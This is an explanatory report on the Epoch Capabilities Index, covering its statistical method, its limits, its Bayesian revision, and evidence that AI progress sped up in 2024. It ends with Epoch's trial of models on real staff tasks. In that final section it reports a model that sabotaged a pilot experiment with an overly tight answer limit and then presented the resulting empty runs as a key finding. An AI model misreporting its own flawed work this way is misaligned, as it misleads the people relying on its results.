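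The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how much precision is lost near the top of a benchmark's range. It uses Epoch's public code and a simplified model in which scores vary randomly by the same amount at every level. In this model, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. According to the post, real scores vary less near the ends of the range, so precision probably falls by less than this fivefold difference.

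### What one number leaves out

A single number can't describe a model that is much better at some things than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google more on images.

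They also cite an earlier analysis by Burnham, which found that two patterns explained most of the variation in scores in much the same data. One was roughly general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a Math-ECI of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing the work of the researcher who leads the index, gives an example from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the highest general ECI at 166, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, but on software engineering Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. The general ranking would have misled anyone choosing a model for programming, though only by a few points.

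A single score works much less well when the scale also includes people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore estimates four abilities for each model and each group of people: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which mostly covers older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a version with one ability.

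But the four-axis version needs more assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six for each model or group, and repeated runs produced different sets of four abilities. To get consistent results, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The improvement might also be smaller for a ranking of AI models alone, because the comparison included people and the puzzles they find easy, where a single scale does worst. For tracking AI models over time, one number seems a reasonable compromise, since it predicts most scores fairly well and doesn't require assuming that newer models are better.

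The choice of benchmarks also affects what "general" capability means. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They used whole-benchmark scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one test into two similar halves would give it twice the weight.

### Whether a point means the same everywhere

Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the index is like IQ in this respect, and that its step sizes come from modelling assumptions.

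The formula uses an S-shaped curve, so each extra point multiplies a model's odds on a given test (its expected score divided by the remaining percentage) by a fixed factor. With a slope of 0.15, ten points multiply the odds by about 4.5, wherever on the scale the model starts. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which each point adds a fixed number of percentage points. It fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the curve, so the data do not show which kind of step is right.

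In a version of the fit that included older models, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1 unit, or roughly 24 ECI points, while the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units, or roughly 15 points. Many people were nonetheless more impressed by the earlier jump. Ho and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 seemed less of a leap because so many other models had come out since GPT-4. They add that the estimates for early models are especially unreliable.

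The link with time horizons helps somewhat, because it ties equal steps on the index to something outside it. Each gain of about 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling in the length of task a model could complete. But treating every doubling as equal progress is also a choice, and METR's measure came from software tasks. These choices affect the ranking of models much less than the size of the gaps between them. Comparisons of the rate of progress in different periods are also more sensitive than the ranking, because a scale stretched at the top would make steady progress look like acceleration.

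### Inflated scores

Contamination and training aimed at particular tests can raise benchmark scores and therefore the index, so Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may overestimate some models. Epoch adds that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, seem to optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models may be larger than the index shows. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch's own runs and independent leaderboards reduce that problem because they report unflattering scores too.

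Ho and colleagues looked for signs of training targeted at particular benchmarks. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from 9 optimized-for benchmarks and once from 10 others, all from 2024 or later. Estimates from the optimized-for group were higher by 0.12 units, about 3 ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences about that large, so the result was not statistically significant.

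This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could easily miss a real effect. It included only 19 benchmarks, and developers can train for a benchmark without reporting a score on it. Training on material that resembles many benchmarks would also raise both groups' scores together, leaving no difference to detect.

### The Bayesian revision

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. Epoch's *Our latest work* says the new version, by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

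The old method produced one best value for each model, and Epoch estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling the scores and repeating the fit many times. The resulting ranges often overlapped. In Epoch's older figures, GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). Overlapping ranges don't show how likely it is that Fable was better, because errors can affect both models at once. For example, if the estimated difficulty of a test they both took is too low, both ECI scores will be too low.

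The Bayesian method uses the same formula but produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, with sets that fit the scores better appearing more often. A model's ECI is now its average across these sets, and its 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values. Every set contains all the models, so the probability that one model is more capable than another can be estimated as the share of sets in which its capability is higher.

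The new method also models random variation more realistically. Each benchmark has its own amount of noise, which shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. By a rough calculation, this makes a capability estimate based on a score of 95% a little over twice as imprecise as one based on a score of 50%. In the simplified model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, it is about five times as imprecise.

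Epoch used to anchor the scale to a single benchmark. It now constrains the average difficulty and average slope of all the benchmarks, then rescales every set of scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

Saturation now affects which models qualify for an ECI score. A model used to need any four benchmark scores, but now at least four must fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment. Epoch uses all of a qualifying model's scores. A very strong model that has taken mostly saturated tests could therefore have no ECI score until someone runs it on harder ones.

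The ranges cover the uncertainty from noisy and missing scores. They don't include the possibility that the scores are inflated, or that one number and an S-shaped curve don't describe each model correctly.

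## Whether AI capability has grown faster since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models from different years on one scale, so researchers can plot the highest score at each date and check whether the line gets steeper. Epoch has done this several times, and each time it found that the line got steeper in 2024. Its estimates of the date differ by about five months, and its estimates of the new growth rate range from slightly less than double the old rate to slightly more than double.

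### Three estimates of the speed-up

Ho and colleagues made the first estimate in the 2025 paper behind the index. Over their whole dataset, the record rose by about 0.55 of the paper's units a year, or 13 ECI points. They then fitted two straight lines joined at a break, and the best-fitting date for the break was April 2024. The record rose by 0.352 units a year before then (about 8 ECI points) and by 0.689 units a year afterwards (about 16). The later pace was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling that the paper set as its threshold for detecting an acceleration.

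They also tested the procedure on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In one simulation, the pace of AI progress suddenly doubled while new benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate. The procedure detected the doubling within two to three months, using only benchmark scores with a moderate amount of random noise. Noise affected detection time more than anything else did. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

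In simulations with no acceleration, however, the procedure reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the period. If the prior probability of an acceleration is 50% and the procedure never misses a real one, a detection raises that probability only to about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further study. The real data fell just short of the threshold, but this matters little because passing it would have been weak evidence too.

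In December 2025, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 149 models released over the previous four years. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. When Epoch resampled the data, 90% of the estimated speed-ups fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and the break date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the resampled datasets, even after a penalty for complexity. Epoch did not compare them with a smooth exponential curve, which would mean that progress had been accelerating throughout.

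In September 2026, Epoch AI sorted the models by type instead of searching for a break. It fitted one line to the 10 non-reasoning models that had set records for their type, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the 13 reasoning models that had done the same, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

| Analysis | Earlier pace (ECI points a year) | Later pace (ECI points a year) | Start of the faster pace |
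|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 8 | about 16 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6 | 14 | September 2024 |

The dates differ largely because of how Epoch drew the lines. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. In the September 2026 analysis, the reasoning line starts at 137.3 on that date, while the non-reasoning line is at about 132.6. The gap of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the older pace. The December 2025 analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not show a sudden jump. If we extend the September 2026 analysis's two lines backwards, they cross in about February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet will therefore tend to put the break several months before the first reasoning models.

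One entry in the December data may also have made the break look earlier. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132 and a date of May 2024. The newer data list a May version of that model, which scores 127, and a September version, which scores 133.

The estimate of the earlier pace depends on where the line starts. According to Stewart, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. A line that begins with GPT-4 includes that slow year but leaves out the gains just before it. In the December data, the record rose from 104 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4, or about 17 points a year, which is as fast as any period since. But the early scores are very uncertain, and starting from a Google model released five days after Gopher gives 13 points a year. Some of the speed-up in 2024 may therefore have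 been a recovery from an unusually slow year.

### Predicting later data

More complicated curves can fit existing data better, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) judged curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It chose in advance to compare the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months.

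Epoch compared eight curves. One was a straight line. Two allowed a change of pace, either through at most one break or through separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five bent upwards continuously, ranging from nearly straight to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch applied all eight to four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
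- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from answers to individual questions on FrontierMath, MATH Level 5, Mock AIME and other tests
- a similar index built from results on WeirdML V2

The first three showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, and they showed a one-time jump followed by progress roughly two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI changed which models it counted, for example by using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

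These three results are not fully independent, because the ECI includes some of the mathematics tests in the mathematics index. Epoch also knew that reasoning models had done well when it decided to give them their own line, so that option had some benefit of hindsight.

WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives models unusually few resources. A model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real speed-up.

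The exception matters because the three measures that sped up draw mostly on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both subjects. Both also suit reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a good score, because a computer can check the answers automatically. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Two tests that Epoch launched in 2026 are too new to show whether progress sped up in 2024. One uses Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that the best models could barely win in the spring of 2026. By October they won more than nine in ten runs at its basic difficulty, Stewart reported. That is fast progress outside mathematics and programming, but a win in a video game, like a result in those fields, is easy to check. In the other test, EBR-bench, models play a complex board game repeatedly. By July,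 Epoch had seen little evidence that they learned from experience, according to Stewart.

### One step up, or continuing acceleration

Scores since September 2024 suggest that the change from 6 to 14 points a year was a single step up to a new steady pace. If it were part of a longer acceleration, the pace would keep rising to 20 points a year and beyond. All 13 record-setting reasoning models in the September 2026 analysis lie within about 2 points of the straight line. The record rose at 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and at 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

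Steady growth on the index can still be very fast growth by other measures. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch launched the index, a gain of 14 points a year would mean that the length of task models can complete doubles about every four months. Whether the index rises in a straight line also depends on how its step size is defined, which is partly convention.

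The line gives a forecast to compare newer models with. For each date, Epoch AI published a 90% prediction interval, a range that should contain the score of the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. The interval accounts for both the uncertainty in the line and how far models usually fall from it.

GPT-6 Astra came out around the start of September 2026. Lee gave it a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October its score had risen to 169, according to Stewart. Both scores are within the interval for 3 September, which runs from 162.0 to 170.8, with the line at 165.3.

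Claude Fable 5.2, with an ECI score of 174, is closer to the edge of the interval. Mollick (2026) reviewed it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* for its public launch on about 9 November. The top of the interval was 173.7 on 5 November and 174.1 on 12 November, so rounding alone could put the model on either side. At 14 points a year, the trend line would not reach 174 until about April 2027, so Fable 5.2 is roughly five months ahead.

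But its score and the interval come from different versions of the scale. Epoch calculated the interval from its 1 September data, then switched to the Bayesian method on 4 November, a few days before Fable 5.2 came out. Even before the switch, Astra's score rose 3 points between September and October, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose 2. Scores can change like this when Epoch adds benchmarks or new results, because every model's score depends on the whole dataset. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar rise of 3 points, it would have been about 171 on the September scale, well inside the interval. For a fair comparison, Epoch would need to recalculate the whole trend on the new scale.

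Even on a consistent scale, one score at the top edge of the interval would be weak evidence of further acceleration, because the interval is designed so that about one record in 20 should land above it by chance. Several records in a row near the top would be much more convincing.

### Whether the faster pace can last

Part of the recent progress may have come from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that cannot last. Reinforcement learning used to account for a small share of the computing power used in training, so developers could increase it quickly at little extra cost. In notes to its December 2025 data, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% as much computing on reinforcement learning for o3, released in April 2025, as on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. For Grok 4, which xAI released three months later, Epoch's estimate was between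 10% and 100%.

Raising reinforcement learning compute from 10% to 100% of pretraining compute less than doubles total training compute. Another tenfold increase would multiply the total by more than five. So once reinforcement learning is as large as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as developers can expand their total computing power. If most of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning starting at a low level, progress should slow at around that stage.

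The records set since Grok 4 are above the line, and there was no sign of a slowdown by June 2026, almost a year after its release. This counts against the idea that the effect would fade quickly. It doesn't rule out a later slowdown, because Epoch AI's figures are rough and other developers may still have had room to increase their reinforcement learning. Developers also began letting models use more computing on each answer around the same time, and Epoch AI could not separate the effects of the two changes. Spending on that extra computing can't keep growing faster than budgets forever either.

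Better methods are another source of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first measured how much capability rises with computing power in three families of Meta's Llama models, within each of which the training method stays the same. They then credited better methods with the gains that extra computing power could not explain. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year, mostly because the results differed among the three families. The central estimate implies that capability would rise by about 7 ECI points a year even if developers never increased the computing power used for training, roughly half the 13 points a year they found overall.

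Ho and colleagues say the trend could change if growth in computing power slows or if AI systems speed up AI research. They also found that a forecast extending the trend at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, because it would not have accounted for reasoning models. Their own forecast assumes that the trend continues, and gives a capability of about 4.4 units by October 2028, or roughly 192 on the ECI scale. Extending Epoch's September 2026 line to the same date gives about 195. Both forecasts assume that nothing important changes, so their close agreement is not much reassurance.

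### Epoch's test on its own work

A rising index doesn't show how much more useful models have become at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this in October by giving six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, as described in *We tried to automate Epoch*. According to Stewart, the 11 tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

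Epoch graded the results against lists of requirements it would apply to its own employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. Nor does that score mean that a model has done 65% of the job, since the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. For example, models were good at suggesting research directions but worse at designing feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

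In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None of the six met the standard for employees.

This is compatible with a high ECI score. The index compares models with one another, so even the highest score doesn't mean that an employer would accept the model's work. Most benchmarks also set well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to grade, the kind on which models did best at Epoch too. A person has to find and fix every remaining mistake, so a model can improve a great deal before it saves much work. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI's economic effects have grown more slowly than its benchmark scores.

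The test is small, however, and covers one organization whose staff set the standard. It also allows only one attempt, which is stricter than most workplaces, where a new employee would get comments on a first draft. Epoch had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates basic charting in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test's scores low, so a fair measure of progress would also have to count those tasks.
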